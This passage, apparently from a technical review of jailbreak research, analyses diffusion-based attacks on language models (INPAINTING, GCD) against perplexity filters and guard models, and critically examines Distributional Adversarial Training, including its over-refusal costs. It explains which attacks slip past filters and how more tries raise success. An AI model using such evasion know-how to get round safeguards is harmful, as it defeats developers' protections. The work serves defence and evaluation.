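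They take this as a sign that the prompts are meaningful, but perplexity can't show that. One of their published examples repeats a long clause almost word for word, and another begins in the middle of a sentence. These prompts resemble scraps of web pages more than messages to an assistant. A perplexity filter has no basis for flagging them, since language models are trained on such text.

Wang and colleagues report average perplexities for DiffusionAttacker and five other attacks, again measured with the target model. The five include AdvPrompter, a language model trained to write readable suffixes, and both attacks called AutoDAN.

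| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 7B | Mistral 7B | Alpaca 7B with safety training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 1,720 | 1,401 | 1,487 | 1,372 |
| AutoDAN (Liu) | 53 | 65 | 51 | 47 |
| AutoDAN (Zhu) | 45 | 42 | 49 | 41 |
| AdvPrompter | 45 | 45 | 43 | 47 |
| COLD-Attack | 39 | 38 | 38 | 43 |
| DiffusionAttacker | 35 | 36 | 40 | 39 |

DiffusionAttacker has the lowest average perplexity on three of the four targets, but it leads COLD-Attack by at most five points, which hardly matters for a filter. Turbal and colleagues found that 10% of ordinary requests have a perplexity above 378 on Llama 3 8B, so typical prompts from all five fluent attacks would easily pass a filter set at that threshold. COLD-Attack doesn't use a diffusion model, and the averages for both AutoDANs and AdvPrompter are not much higher.

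The average perplexities for GCG are not very precise. On Llama 3, the standard deviation is 1,513, nearly as large as the mean. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so a minority of suffixes with extremely high perplexity probably raises the average. Medians would describe GCG better but probably wouldn't change its place in the table.

### Greedy Coordinate Diffusion under a filter

Turbal and colleagues measured how a self-perplexity filter changes attack success rates. For each target, they set the threshold to reject 10% of the 5,000 ordinary requests and counted every rejected attack as a failure. They used the same judge and 48 requests as in their main comparison. Each attack had at most an hour per request, so the rates for INPAINTING are not comparable with those from its original experiments.

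| Target | Mean self-perplexity of GCD's prompts | Filter threshold | GCG, without → with filter | INPAINTING, without → with filter | GCD, without → with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 78 | 378 | 0% → 0% | 23% → 23% | 85% → 85% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 105 | 536 | 69% → 0% | 85% → 85% | 98% → 98% |
| Mistral 7B | 44 | 245 | 77% → 0% | 90% → 90% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 304 | 4% → 0% | 29% → 29% | 71% → 71% |

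The filter removed all of GCG's successes and none of INPAINTING's or GCD's. GCD's result was nearly certain from the start because its loss includes a fluency term and, even in the test without a filter, the attack discarded prompts above the threshold before choosing the final one. GCD's figures with and without the filter are therefore not independent measurements.

INPAINTING's unchanged rates are better evidence, because the method doesn't use the target and isn't designed to lower the perplexity. But the filter didn't lower the rates of PAIR, TAP and AutoDAN either. The test separates attacks that produce natural language from those that don't, and provides little evidence about diffusion in particular.

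GCG also ran without adaptation to the filter. The experiments with bigrams suggest that an adapted version could have kept some of its successes, at least under a more lenient threshold. Even at this fairly strict threshold, the filter stopped only two of the 25 direct requests in plain English that Mistral answered.

GCD's prompts have a higher perplexity on Qwen than on Llama 3 8B, although Qwen is easier to attack. Turbal and colleagues suggest that this is because the attack succeeds quickly and stops soon after, which leaves the fluency term less time to lower the perplexity. But dividing each perplexity by the model's threshold nearly removes the difference, since the result is about a fifth on all four models. Qwen may simply give higher perplexities to text in general.

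### Fluency without a penalty

Turbal and colleagues also ran GCD on Llama 3 8B without the fluency term.

| Version of GCD | Mean self-perplexity | ASR with the filter | StrongREJECT score with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the fluency term | 78 | 85% | 0.72 |
| Without the fluency term | 949 | 17% | 0.14 |

The diffusion model proposed the tokens in both versions, but perplexity rose twelvefold, and the number of requests on which the attack got past both the filter and the target fell from 41 to 8. Using a diffusion model is not enough to keep prompts fluent when a search optimises them heavily against a target.

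When the search picks tokens from the diffusion model's shortlists only by their effect on the attack loss, small drops in probability can add up to a high perplexity. Suppose the most natural token always has a probability of 0.25, and the search always picks one with a probability of 0.01. Each token is plausible enough to make the shortlist, but the perplexity of the prompt rises from 4 to 100. INPAINTING avoids this problem because it doesn't optimise against the target.

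In DiffusionAttacker too, a trained diffusion model made the prompts much more fluent, and searching over individual tokens undid part of the gain. When Wang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with random starting vectors, the average perplexity on Llama 3 rose from 35 to 299. When they kept the diffusion model but searched by swapping tokens, it rose to 84.

A penalty alone isn't enough either, as Guo and colleagues and Jain and colleagues both found when they added one to GCG. GCD seems to need both parts. The diffusion model proposes tokens that include a fluent choice, and the penalty makes the search pick it. Confirming this would require testing all four combinations, with and without each part, on the same target with the same amount of computation.

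### Guard models

A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts safe or unsafe, so it can reject a fluent prompt for its content. Turbal and colleagues used Llama Guard 3-1B, a small guard model from Meta, and counted an attack as successful only if the guard labelled the prompt safe and the target gave a harmful answer. The table shows the ASR with and without the guard.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 70B |
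|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 0% → 0% | 69% → 0% | 77% → 0% | 4% → 0% |
| AutoDAN | 0% → 0% | 92% → 0% | 96% → 2% | 0% → 0% |
| PAIR | 4% → 2% | 25% → 2% | 42% → 6% | 21% → 10% |
| TAP | 6% → 6% | 33% → 4% | 50% → 6% | 17% → 15% |
| INPAINTING | 23% → 13% | 85% → 27% | 90% → 21% | 29% → 10% |
| GCD, prepared for the guard | 85% → 88% | 98% → 85% | 100% → 98% | 71% → 65% |

The guard model blocked many prompts that had passed the perplexity filter. AutoDAN's success rate on Qwen stayed at 92% under the perplexity filter but fell to 0% under the guard model. INPAINTING lost between 45% and 77% of its successes under the guard model, but on Qwen and Mistral it still did better than every attack except GCD.

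GCD's results are not directly comparable with the others, because Turbal and colleagues reran it in a configuration made for this test. With the ordinary configuration on Llama 3 8B, its ASR behind the guard was 0%, but the guard was almost useless against the configuration made for the test. The prompts from that configuration were also less fluent, with average self-perplexities of 79 to 181, though these are still far below the perplexity filter's thresholds.

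INPAINTING's 27% on Qwen is probably not an upper limit, since more tries would likely find working prompts that the guard misses. The test covers only one small guard model, and a larger one might catch more.

### Fluent prompts that ask for something else

Fluency is how naturally a prompt reads, and faithfulness is whether the answer still serves the attacker's goal. If an attacker wants to know when the train leaves, *When does the café close?* is fluent but useless. GCG keeps the original request and adds a string of gibberish after it, so its prompts are faithful but not fluent.

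A faithful prompt can still get a poor answer. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much less useful a model's answers become when it is jailbroken. This is difficult to do with harmful requests, because judging the answers takes expertise and there is usually no version of the model without safety training to compare with. So they used harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers, and made models refuse them through either an instruction or further training. They then jailbroke the models and checked whether the answers were right.

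The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

$$\mathrm{JTax} = \frac{\mathrm{BaseUtil} - \mathrm{JailUtil}}{\mathrm{BaseUtil}}.$$

BaseUtil is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse. JailUtil is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answers. Suppose a model has a BaseUtil of 90%, and after a jailbreak it answers 60 out of 100 questions and gets 27 right. JailUtil is 27/60, or 45%, and the tax is (90 − 45)/90, or 50%. The 40 refusals lower the attack's success rate but don't count towards the tax.

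The loss of accuracy varied widely between attacks. On school mathematics problems, PAIR reduced Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy by 91%, from 94% to about 8%. Filling the prompt with examples of compliant answers, or retraining the model to answer, barely reduced accuracy. The model still had the knowledge to solve the problems, but rewriting the question damaged its answers.

Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate and its tax. GCG and TAP, for example, got past the refusals about equally often on the mathematics problems but had very different taxes. The tax was not lower for larger models or consistently higher for harder problems.

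Accuracy fell less when the refusals came from a model's real safety training. Nikolić and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to involve harmful subjects, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused most of them. PAIR and TAP got answers in over 99% of cases, and the largest loss of accuracy for any attack was 26%. The 91% figure may therefore overstate how much accuracy an attacker would lose in practice, although attackers would rarely want a jailbreak for arithmetic.

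### How faithful are the diffusion attacks?

None of the eight attacks in the jailbreak tax study uses a diffusion model. The nearest substitute is the StrongREJECT score, which Turbal and colleagues report alongside the ASR for this purpose. These are their results on Qwen-2.5-7B without any filter.

| Attack | ASR, HarmBench classifier | Mean StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 25% | 0.52 |
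| TAP | 33% | 0.51 |
| GCG | 69% | 0.49 |
| INPAINTING | 85% | 0.43 |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 0.81 |
| GCD | 98% | 0.78 |

INPAINTING has a high success rate but the lowest StrongREJECT score of the six. The HarmBench classifier accepted 41 of INPAINTING's 48 answers. Even if the other seven scored zero, the accepted ones would average only about 0.50, so many of them must have been vague, hedged or only loosely related to the request. AutoDAN's accepted answers could average up to 0.88 by the same calculation.

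This fits how INPAINTING works, because the method doesn't check whether a prompt still matches the attacker's goal. GCD pushes the target model to begin its answer by restating the goal, then selects prompts by how harmful the full answers are. These two steps probably explain much of its higher score.

But INPAINTING scored 0.74 on Mistral, with an ASR of 90%, so the low score is not typical of the attack. INPAINTING writes its prompts without using the target model, so prompts that had drifted from the request should have led to weak answers from both models. Qwen may have answered more cautiously without refusing outright, which would explain much of its lower score.

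The StrongREJECT score is also a doubtful measure of the tax. PAIR scores higher than INPAINTING, although it removed most of the accuracy in the mathematics test. The HarmBench classifier accepted only 12 of PAIR's 48 answers. Even if those 12 all got full marks, the 36 rejected answers must average at least 0.35, so StrongREJECT evidently gives partial credit to many answers that the classifier rejects.

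The mathematics problems would be a better test of both diffusion attacks, though probably a hard one for INPAINTING. For example, a problem might be to calculate a train's arrival time from its departure time, speed and route length. INPAINTING would start from a response opening such as *Here is the arrival time* and have the diffusion model write the question. The model would have to invent the three numbers because the opening contains none of them, so the target could answer the invented question correctly without solving the original one. Any harmful request that depends on specific details would cause the same difficulty, unless the fixed response already contains them.

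## Comparing success and cost across studies

INPAINTING jailbroke Llama 3 8B on every request in *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, but on only 23% of requests in tests by Turbal and colleagues. The two teams' results also differ for three older attacks. Their results on Qwen-2.5-7B are mostly closer.

| Attack | Llama 3 8B, Lüdke | Llama 3 8B, Turbal | Qwen-2.5-7B, Lüdke | Qwen-2.5-7B, Turbal |
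|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPAINTING | 100% | 23% | 100% | 85% |
| GCG | 70% | 0% | 96% | 69% |
| AutoDAN | 59% | 0% | 97% | 92% |
| PAIR | 25% | 4% | 57% | 25% |

In Turbal and colleagues' test on Llama 3 8B, PAIR did no better than sending the requests unchanged, and GCG and AutoDAN did worse.

### What could explain the gap

Both teams took their requests from JailbreakBench. Lüdke and colleagues used all 100, while Turbal and colleagues removed two for legal reasons and tested 48 of the remaining 98. The selection alone can't explain the gap for GCG or INPAINTING. GCG failed on 30 requests in the larger test, so even if all 30 were among the 48, it would still have succeeded on 18 (38%). INPAINTING would have succeeded on all 48. The selection alone could explain PAIR's drop, but this is very unlikely.

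The judges differ too. Lüdke and colleagues count a StrongREJECT score above 0.5 as a success, while Turbal and colleagues use the HarmBench classifier. Turbal and colleagues also report mean StrongREJECT scores, which put an upper limit on how many answers could count as successes under Lüdke and colleagues' rule. INPAINTING's mean of 0.158 over 48 answers gives a total of about 7.6, so at most 15 answers can have scored above 0.5.

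| Attack on Llama 3 8B | ASR, HarmBench classifier | Mean StrongREJECT score | Highest possible ASR at 0.5 | ASR, Lüdke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INPAINTING | 23% | 0.158 | 31% | 100% |
| GCG | 0% | 0.010 | 2% | 70% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 0.157 | 31% | 59% |
| PAIR | 4% | 0.144 | 27% | 25% |

The choice of judge could therefore explain all of PAIR's gap and up to half of AutoDAN's, but very little of the other two gaps.

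The number of tries probably matters most for INPAINTING, since Lüdke and colleagues allowed 2,000 per request. Turbal and colleagues found no public code at the time, so they did not run the attack themselves. They took prompts that they describe as publicly released, kept the 32 with the lowest loss on the target opening, and counted only the candidate that GPT-4o picked as the most harmful.

They don't say how many prompts they started from or which diffusion model generated them. It is also unclear where the prompts came from, because Lüdke and colleagues say in the current version of their paper that they do not release the prompts they generated. If the prompts date from the first version of the experiments, LLaDA 8B generated them, and the bug that Limbach and colleagues later reported may have affected them.

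The number of tries could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose that one prompt in 125 works on Llama 3 8B, whatever the request. An attacker who tries 32 random prompts and recognises any success would break 23% of requests, while one who tries 2,000 would break practically all of them. Both published rates could therefore describe equally strong attacks. If one prompt in 17 worked on Qwen, the same numbers of tries would break 86% and practically 100% of requests. Two targets can therefore both show a success rate of practically 100% after thousands of tries, even if a single prompt is about seven times as likely to work on one as on the other.

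Turbal and colleagues did not select prompts at random, but their selection could still miss a working one, so this is only an illustration. In the closest measurement, Limbach and colleagues gave INPAINTING 512 tries per request on Llama 3 8B and got an ASR of 88% with the HarmBench classifier. A quarter as many tries and a different judge therefore account for only about 12 of the 77 points. The rest must come from reducing 512 tries to one selected prompt, from changes to the target, or from the prompts themselves.

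Counting more answers also greatly raises GCG's measured success rate. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, ran GCG for 250 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in dispute. It succeeded on 37% of requests with one answer to the final prompt and on 79% with 50 answers. Another table in the paper gives 32% and 65%. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, instead judged an answer at every step of the search and counted any success, which gave a success rate of 77%.

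Lüdke and colleagues may have counted GCG's successes in a similar way, since they measure how each attack's success grows with the number of prompts it tries. If so, their 70% is not comparable to a rate based on one final prompt.

Turbal and colleagues directly measured the effect of one cause, compressing the target to four bits per weight. GCG's ASR was 0% on the compressed model and 25% on the uncompressed one. They suspect that compression makes GCG's gradient estimates less accurate. In the position paper on evaluations, Beyer and colleagues found a smaller effect when they compressed Llama 3.1 8B to eight bits per weight, with GCG's ASR falling from 77% to 71%. Neither team tested how compression affects the other three attacks. For INPAINTING, it can only affect which prompt is selected and how the target answers it.

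The one-hour limit per request plausibly explains GCG's result. Turbal and colleagues suggest that GCG may have needed more time, but they did not run it for longer to check. AutoDAN's 0% is harder to explain, because AutoDAN doesn't use gradients and, in the sampling study, Beyer and colleagues found that its handwritten starting prompts already worked well on Llama 3.1 8B before any search.

Small implementation details can also produce gaps of this size. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B in several reasonable ways, and its ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system message and fell to 47% without one. On Llama 2, ASR was 91% when the target opening included the invisible space that normally begins the model's answers, and 63% without it.

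Both teams found INPAINTING stronger than GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR on Llama 3 8B. But AutoDAN beat INPAINTING on Qwen and Mistral in Turbal and colleagues' test.

### Judges under attack

Automated judges make more mistakes on attacked models than on ordinary text, so the two teams' rates could have been wrong even if they had agreed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) describes a human audit in which leading judges did no better than chance on average under the unusual conditions that attacks and different targets create.

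Judges also miss harmful answers. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changes such as a different writing style could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points. An attack that leads the target model to answer in an unusual style could therefore look weaker than it is.

These errors affect some attacks and models more than others, so the ranking of two attacks can depend on the judge. Beyer and colleagues scored about 5.3 million answers, from ten attacks on 25 models, with both StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier. StrongREJECT generally gave lower success rates, but the difference between the judges varied, reaching 25% for some attacks and 24% for some models.

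Their case study of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how this can mislead. An automated judge rated o1's responses safe on about 88% of 313 harmful requests and Claude's on about 79%, a difference that chance would rarely produce. Human raters rated 92% of o1's responses and 90% of Claude's safe, a difference that chance could easily produce. The judge underestimated the safety of both models, but underestimated Claude's more.

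In the sampling study, two people checked 400 answers that StrongREJECT had scored as harmful. Beyer and colleagues report that 59% of these positives were correct when one answer was sampled per request, and 54% when only one of many sampled answers was positive. But their corrected success rates imply a precision of nearly 80% for single answers. GCG's 32% on Llama 3.1 8B, for example, falls only to 25%, while multiplying it by 0.59 would give 19%. Either the reported precision or the corrected rates must be wrong, so it is unclear how unreliable StrongREJECT was.

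### Operations, messages and minutes

Lüdke and colleagues compare attacks by the number of arithmetic operations needed to produce the prompts, added up over all the targets. They don't count the operations the target uses to answer. This favours INPAINTING, because GCG evaluates the target many times while producing a prompt, and those evaluations count, whereas INPAINTING runs the target only afterwards, up to 2,000 times per request.

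Beyer and colleagues propose a budget that covers both kinds of work:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl(C_t^{\text{opt}} + \sum_{k=1}^{n_t} C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}\Bigr) \le B.$$

Here $T$ is the number of search steps, $C_t^{\text{opt}}$ is the compute used by step $t$, $n_t$ is the number of answers the attacker samples after that step, $C_{t,k}^{\text{sample}}$ is the compute used by the $k$-th answer, and $B$ is the total compute budget. On Llama 3.1 8B, one GCG step takes an estimated $3.3 \times 10^{14}$ operations and one 256-token answer takes $3.8 \times 10^{12}$. Processing a new prompt adds about $3.2 \times 10^{12}$.

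With these figures, we can compare the computation needed for 500 steps of GCG and one answer with that needed for 2,000 INPAINTING prompts and one answer to each. We use the usual approximation of two operations per parameter for every token a model processes. At Lüdke and colleagues' settings, LLaDA-MoE needs roughly $1.4 \times 10^{13}$ operations to write a prompt, and the small StrongREJECT model needs about $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ to judge an answer.

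| Cost per request, in units of $10^{15}$ operations | GCG | INPAINTING |
|---|---|---|
| Producing the prompts | 165 | 29 |
| The target's answers | 0.007 | 14 |
| Judging | 0.002 | 3 |
| Total | 165 | 46 |
| Messages sent to the target | 1 | 2,000 |

INPAINTING is the cheaper attack in operations, by a factor of almost six if we count only the prompts and less than four if we count everything. In messages, GCG is 2,000 times cheaper, provided that the attacker can run the search on their own copy of the target or on a similar model. (The table ignores success rates. GCG's single message would usually fail against GPT-5, for example.)

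INPAINTING's advantage over GCG grows when an attacker uses the same prompts on several targets. For six targets of this size, GCG needs about 34 times as many operations to produce the prompts. Including the operations for generating and judging the answers lowers the ratio to between seven and eight, and these operations make up more than three quarters of INPAINTING's total. An attacker who stops at the first success would usually need fewer operations.

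GCG needs much less computation with a shorter search and more sampled answers. In the sampling study, five steps with 50 answers to the resulting prompt succeeded on 46% of requests, compared with 37% for 250 steps and one answer. By the figures above, the shorter version takes about one forty-fifth of the operations. Much of the computation in older attacks may therefore come from default settings that search for too long. Sampling more answers also raises the success rate without any attack. When Beyer and colleagues sent plain harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B 1,000 times each, 71% of the requests got at least one answer that StrongREJECT scored as harmful.

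Turbal and colleagues report running time instead. On A100 graphics processors, GCD took between 5 minutes per request on Mistral 7B and 37 minutes on Llama 3 70B. It took 16 minutes on Llama 3 8B, long enough at their settings and measured speed for the target to score up to about 13,600 drafts. GCD could therefore need several times as many queries as INPAINTING on a service that charges per query.

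Running time also depends on how much of the work an attacker can do in parallel. INPAINTING's prompts are independent of each other, so an attacker with 100 processors could finish in roughly a hundredth of the time. Each step of GCD builds on the one before, so most of those processors would do little to speed up a single search.

In their survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed propose comparing attacks by success rate, transferability, query budget, perplexity and ability to get past defences. They do not include operations or running time, so two attacks could look equal on all five criteria even if one took a hundred times as much computation.

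### A fair comparison

Beyer and colleagues recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate when comparing attacks, and reporting the uncertainty. With 48 requests, the uncertainty is large. INPAINTING's 11 successes give a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 37%. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each attack needs roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

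requests. For rates of 80% and 90%, that is 196, about twice the size of JailbreakBench. Testing both attacks on the same requests can lower the number, because some requests are hard for every attack.

A fair test of INPAINTING, GCD and the older attacks would then work as follows:

1. All attacks use the same requests and the same copy of the target, with the same numerical precision, system message and answer length.
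2. Each attack gets the same total budget, which includes writing the prompts, the target's answers and any judging during the search. The researchers plot success against operations and, separately, against messages to the target.
3. They report how often any try succeeds within the budget, and how often one selected prompt succeeds when they send it again. The first figure matters for an attacker who can keep trying, and the second for one who can't.
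4. Two judges score every answer, and neither of them helps to choose the prompts. People who don't know which attack produced an answer check at least 100 answers per attack, including some that the judges called harmless.

A much smaller experiment could explain most of the disagreement about INPAINTING. Researchers could generate 2,000 prompts for each of 98 requests, send the same prompts to Llama 3 8B at full precision and at four bits per weight, and score all the answers with both judges. They could then calculate the ASR for any number of tries from 1 to 2,000 and apply Turbal and colleagues' selection to the same prompts. This would take 392,000 answers, less than a tenth of the number that Beyer and colleagues scored to compare the two judges. GCG and AutoDAN would need new searches at each precision, because the target's weights affect which prompts they find.

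## Experiments in defence

Perplexity filters let INPAINTING's prompts through, and the guard model that Turbal and colleagues tested stopped only some of them. A developer can also train the target model to refuse such prompts, and a diffusion model can generate as many of these prompts as training requires. In February 2026, Hu and colleagues used INPAINTING to generate this training data in a method they call Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT).

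### The gap in earlier training

Adversarial training attacks a model while it is learning and teaches it to refuse anyway. Models trained this way can resist complicated attack strings and still answer if someone translates a request or puts it in the past tense. Hu and colleagues blame the training data. In principle, training should minimise the average loss over all the prompts $x$ that precede harmful responses $y$ in natural text,

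$$R_{\text{pop}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\,\mathcal{L}(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Bigr],$$

where $\delta$ is the most damaging change to the prompt's embeddings within some limit. In practice, developers average over a short, fixed list of prompts. The search can miss the worst $\delta$ for a prompt, and the list can miss entire ways of asking. According to Hu and colleagues, earlier methods reduced the first error and neglected the second.

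Continuous adversarial training (CAT) shifts the embeddings of the words in a training prompt in whatever direction most weakens the model's refusal, and trains the model to refuse anyway. If a model must not reveal when a train leaves, and its training list contains *When does our train leave?*, CAT may also protect it against odd spellings of that question. It may not help with *What time did the evening service set off last week?*, which uses different words in a different order.

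### The objective, term by term

DAT replaces the fixed list with prompts from a diffusion model and keeps CAT's shifts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DAT}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim D_{\text{harm}},\; x \sim p_{\text{diff}}(x \mid y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\, y,\, y_{\text{ref}})\Bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}.$$

The expectation takes an affirmative response $y$ from a collection $D_{\text{harm}}$ and averages over prompts that the diffusion model writes for it. For each prompt, the maximum looks for the shift $\delta$ that makes the adversarial loss as large as possible. This loss compares the harmful response with a refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$:

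$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) - \log p_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x+\delta).$$

Suppose the model complies with a prompt with probability 0.1 and refuses with probability 0.8. The loss is $\log(0.1/0.8) \approx -2.08$. A harmful shift might change the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.2, which raises the loss to 1.10. Training then adjusts the model's weights until it refuses even with the shift. If the probabilities under the shift became 0.05 and 0.9, for example, the loss would fall to −2.89.

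A model could minimise this loss by refusing everything. The last term discourages that by penalising any change in the model's behaviour on ordinary chat prompts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{ret}}}\bigl[D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\bigr)\bigr].$$

Here $p_{\theta_0}$ is the model before adversarial training, $D_{\text{ret}}$ is a set of prompts from UltraChat, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

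Hu and colleagues prepared the training prompts as follows:

1. For each of 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set, LLaDA 8B wrote 1,000 prompts by inpainting.
2. The target model answered each prompt, and StrongREJECT scored the answers.
3. The 16 prompts with the highest scores for each request went into the training set.

This takes 100,000 prompts to get 1,600, but it takes little compute. Limbach and colleagues measured 1.65 seconds per prompt for a similar process with Llama 3 8B as the target. At that speed, one A100 processor would get through all 100,000 in about two days.

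Hu and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the method. Let $R_{\text{diff}}$ be the average loss when the prompts come from the diffusion model instead of natural text. If the loss always lies between $-M$ and $M$, and the two sources of prompts differ by an average total variation distance of at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}} - R_{\text{diff}}| \le 2M\varepsilon.$$

With $M = 5$ and $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the two averages differ by at most 0.3. But the bound covers every prompt the diffusion model could generate, while DAT still trains on a finite list of 1,600 prompts, the 1.6% that worked best against the target. The loss also has no lower limit unless it is clipped, and Hu and colleagues removed the loss thresholds of the original CAT because this made the models more robust. The bound is therefore a reason to try the method, but no guarantee for the models they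 trained.

### Robustness

Hu and colleagues targeted Llama 3 8B and Qwen-2.5-14B. They trained their own CAT versions for comparison and used published versions of the other hardened models. For each of the 100 requests in JailbreakBench, they used 1,024 INPAINTING prompts, 1,000 Best-of-N tries and 20 PAIR tries, and also sent the plain request 1,000 times. An attack succeeded if any answer scored above 0.5 on StrongREJECT.

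| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Plain request | INPAINTING | Any of the five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| with CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| with LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 1% | 94% | 94% |
| with circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 13% | 92% | 94% |
| with MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| with DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |
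| Qwen-2.5-14B | 92% | 45% | 98% | 27% | 99% | 100% |
| with CAT | 9% | 14% | 11% | 0% | 92% | 93% |
| with MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 75% |
| with DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 1% | 14% | 18% |

Compared with the best earlier defence, DAT cuts INPAINTING's success rate by more than half on Llama and by about four fifths on Qwen.

An attacker could recover some of the lost success rate by trying more prompts. If every request were equally difficult, the fall on Llama from 88% with CAT to 32% with DAT would mean that one prompt in about 2,700 works instead of one in 480. Returning to CAT's rate would then take about 5,600 prompts per request on Llama and about 17,000 on Qwen, where CAT's rate is 92%. Requests vary in difficulty, so extra prompts would probably help less than this.

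The last column mostly repeats the INPAINTING column, because INPAINTING is by far the strongest of the five attacks. The share of requests broken by at least one of the other four attacks would be more informative. The published rates don't give this share, but it can't be lower than the highest of the four rates or higher than their sum.

| Defence | Llama 3 8B, four other attacks | Qwen-2.5-14B, four other attacks |
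|---|---|---|
| CAT | 13–17% | 14–34% |
| MixAT | 4–10% | 5–7% |
| DAT | 8–18% | 5–8% |

DAT is therefore no better than MixAT on either model against attacks not used in its training, and may be worse on Llama. It clearly improves on CAT only on Qwen, mainly because PAIR's success rate falls from 14% to zero. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* reports that DAT improves robustness to a variety of unseen attacks. It does so compared with the original models, but CAT and MixAT had already achieved most of that improvement without a diffusion model.

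### Usefulness and over-refusal

XSTest measures over-refusal with harmless prompts that sound dangerous. An example would be a question about how to shoot good photos of trains. Hu and colleagues also used MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exam questions, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions.

| Target | XSTest compliance | MMLU | ARC, easy | ARC, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
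| Llama 3 8B | 66.0% | 63.8% | 81.5% | 53.0% |
| with CAT | 46.4% | 63.7% | 81.0% | 52.0% |
| with MixAT | 45.6% | 61.2% | 82.7% | 51.3% |
| with DAT | 46.4% | 63.9% | 81.3% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 74.8% | 78.9% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| with CAT | 54.4% | 78.7% | 85.6% | 60.7% |
| with MixAT | 38.8% | 77.8% | 86.2% | 61.9% |
| with DAT | 46.4% | 77.3% | 81.6% | 58.4% |

On Llama, DAT costs nothing beyond what CAT already costs. But both versions comply with fewer than half of the harmless prompts, which few developers would accept in a product. On Qwen, compliance falls by 28 points, and DAT also loses three to five points on ARC, where MixAT loses none. Multiple-choice tests reveal little about over-refusal, so the stable MMLU scores are only mildly reassuring. (The circuit-breaker model scores 67.2% on XSTest, but its training data included that test.)

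A developer can trade robustness against compliance by changing the weight $\lambda$ and the number of steps in the search for $\delta$. When Hu and colleagues varied these settings, DAT resisted INPAINTING better than CAT and MixAT at every level of compliance. With compliance close to the original Llama's, DAT was still about as robust as the earlier methods, but INPAINTING broke those on at least 77% of requests, so avoiding over-refusal means giving up most of DAT's protection. The experiment covered only INPAINTING, and the trade-off could differ for other attacks.

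### What the diffusion prompts contribute

The CAT model is in effect DAT without diffusion prompts, and adding those prompts lowers INPAINTING's success rate on Llama from 88% to 32%. Hu and colleagues write that they used the same optimiser settings for both, but their appendix lists half CAT's learning rate and batch size for DAT on Llama, and twice as many search steps on Qwen. These differences probably can't explain a gap of 56 points, but they could explain small gaps on the other attacks.

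Another version, trained on Llama with diffusion prompts but without the shifts in the embeddings, shows what CAT's part of the method does.

| Version | GCG | Best-of-N | INPAINTING |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts only (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% |
| Both (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% |

The two parts of DAT protect against different attacks, with seemingly little overlap. Training on natural diffusion prompts gave the model almost no protection against scrambled spelling, and training on shifted embeddings gave it little against natural rewording. The model trained only on diffusion prompts even resisted INPAINTING nine points better than full DAT, although that difference could be due to chance.

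Raising the number of prompts per request from 1 to 16 also helped, cutting INPAINTING's success rate on Llama from 54% to 22%. The main results give 32% for what should be the same kind of model. The versions in this experiment may have been stricter, as their XSTest compliance was around 40%.

The most revealing ablation compared training on the 16 best of 1,000 prompts for each request with training on the 16 worst. With compliance held equal, INPAINTING succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the best prompts and on 61% after training on the worst. With only one good prompt per request, it succeeded on 54%, still less often than with 16 bad ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that training prompts must come from the part of natural language that tends to produce harmful answers. But the same diffusion model wrote both sets, and the filter selected prompts by how well they worked on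 the target, not by how natural they were. So the target's feedback may matter as much as the diffusion model. To separate the two effects, one could have an autoregressive model paraphrase each request 1,000 times, apply the same filter and train on the best 16. An uncensored Llama's paraphrases had some success even against MixAT, so training on filtered paraphrases might work fairly well.

### Would DAT survive an attacker who prepares for it?

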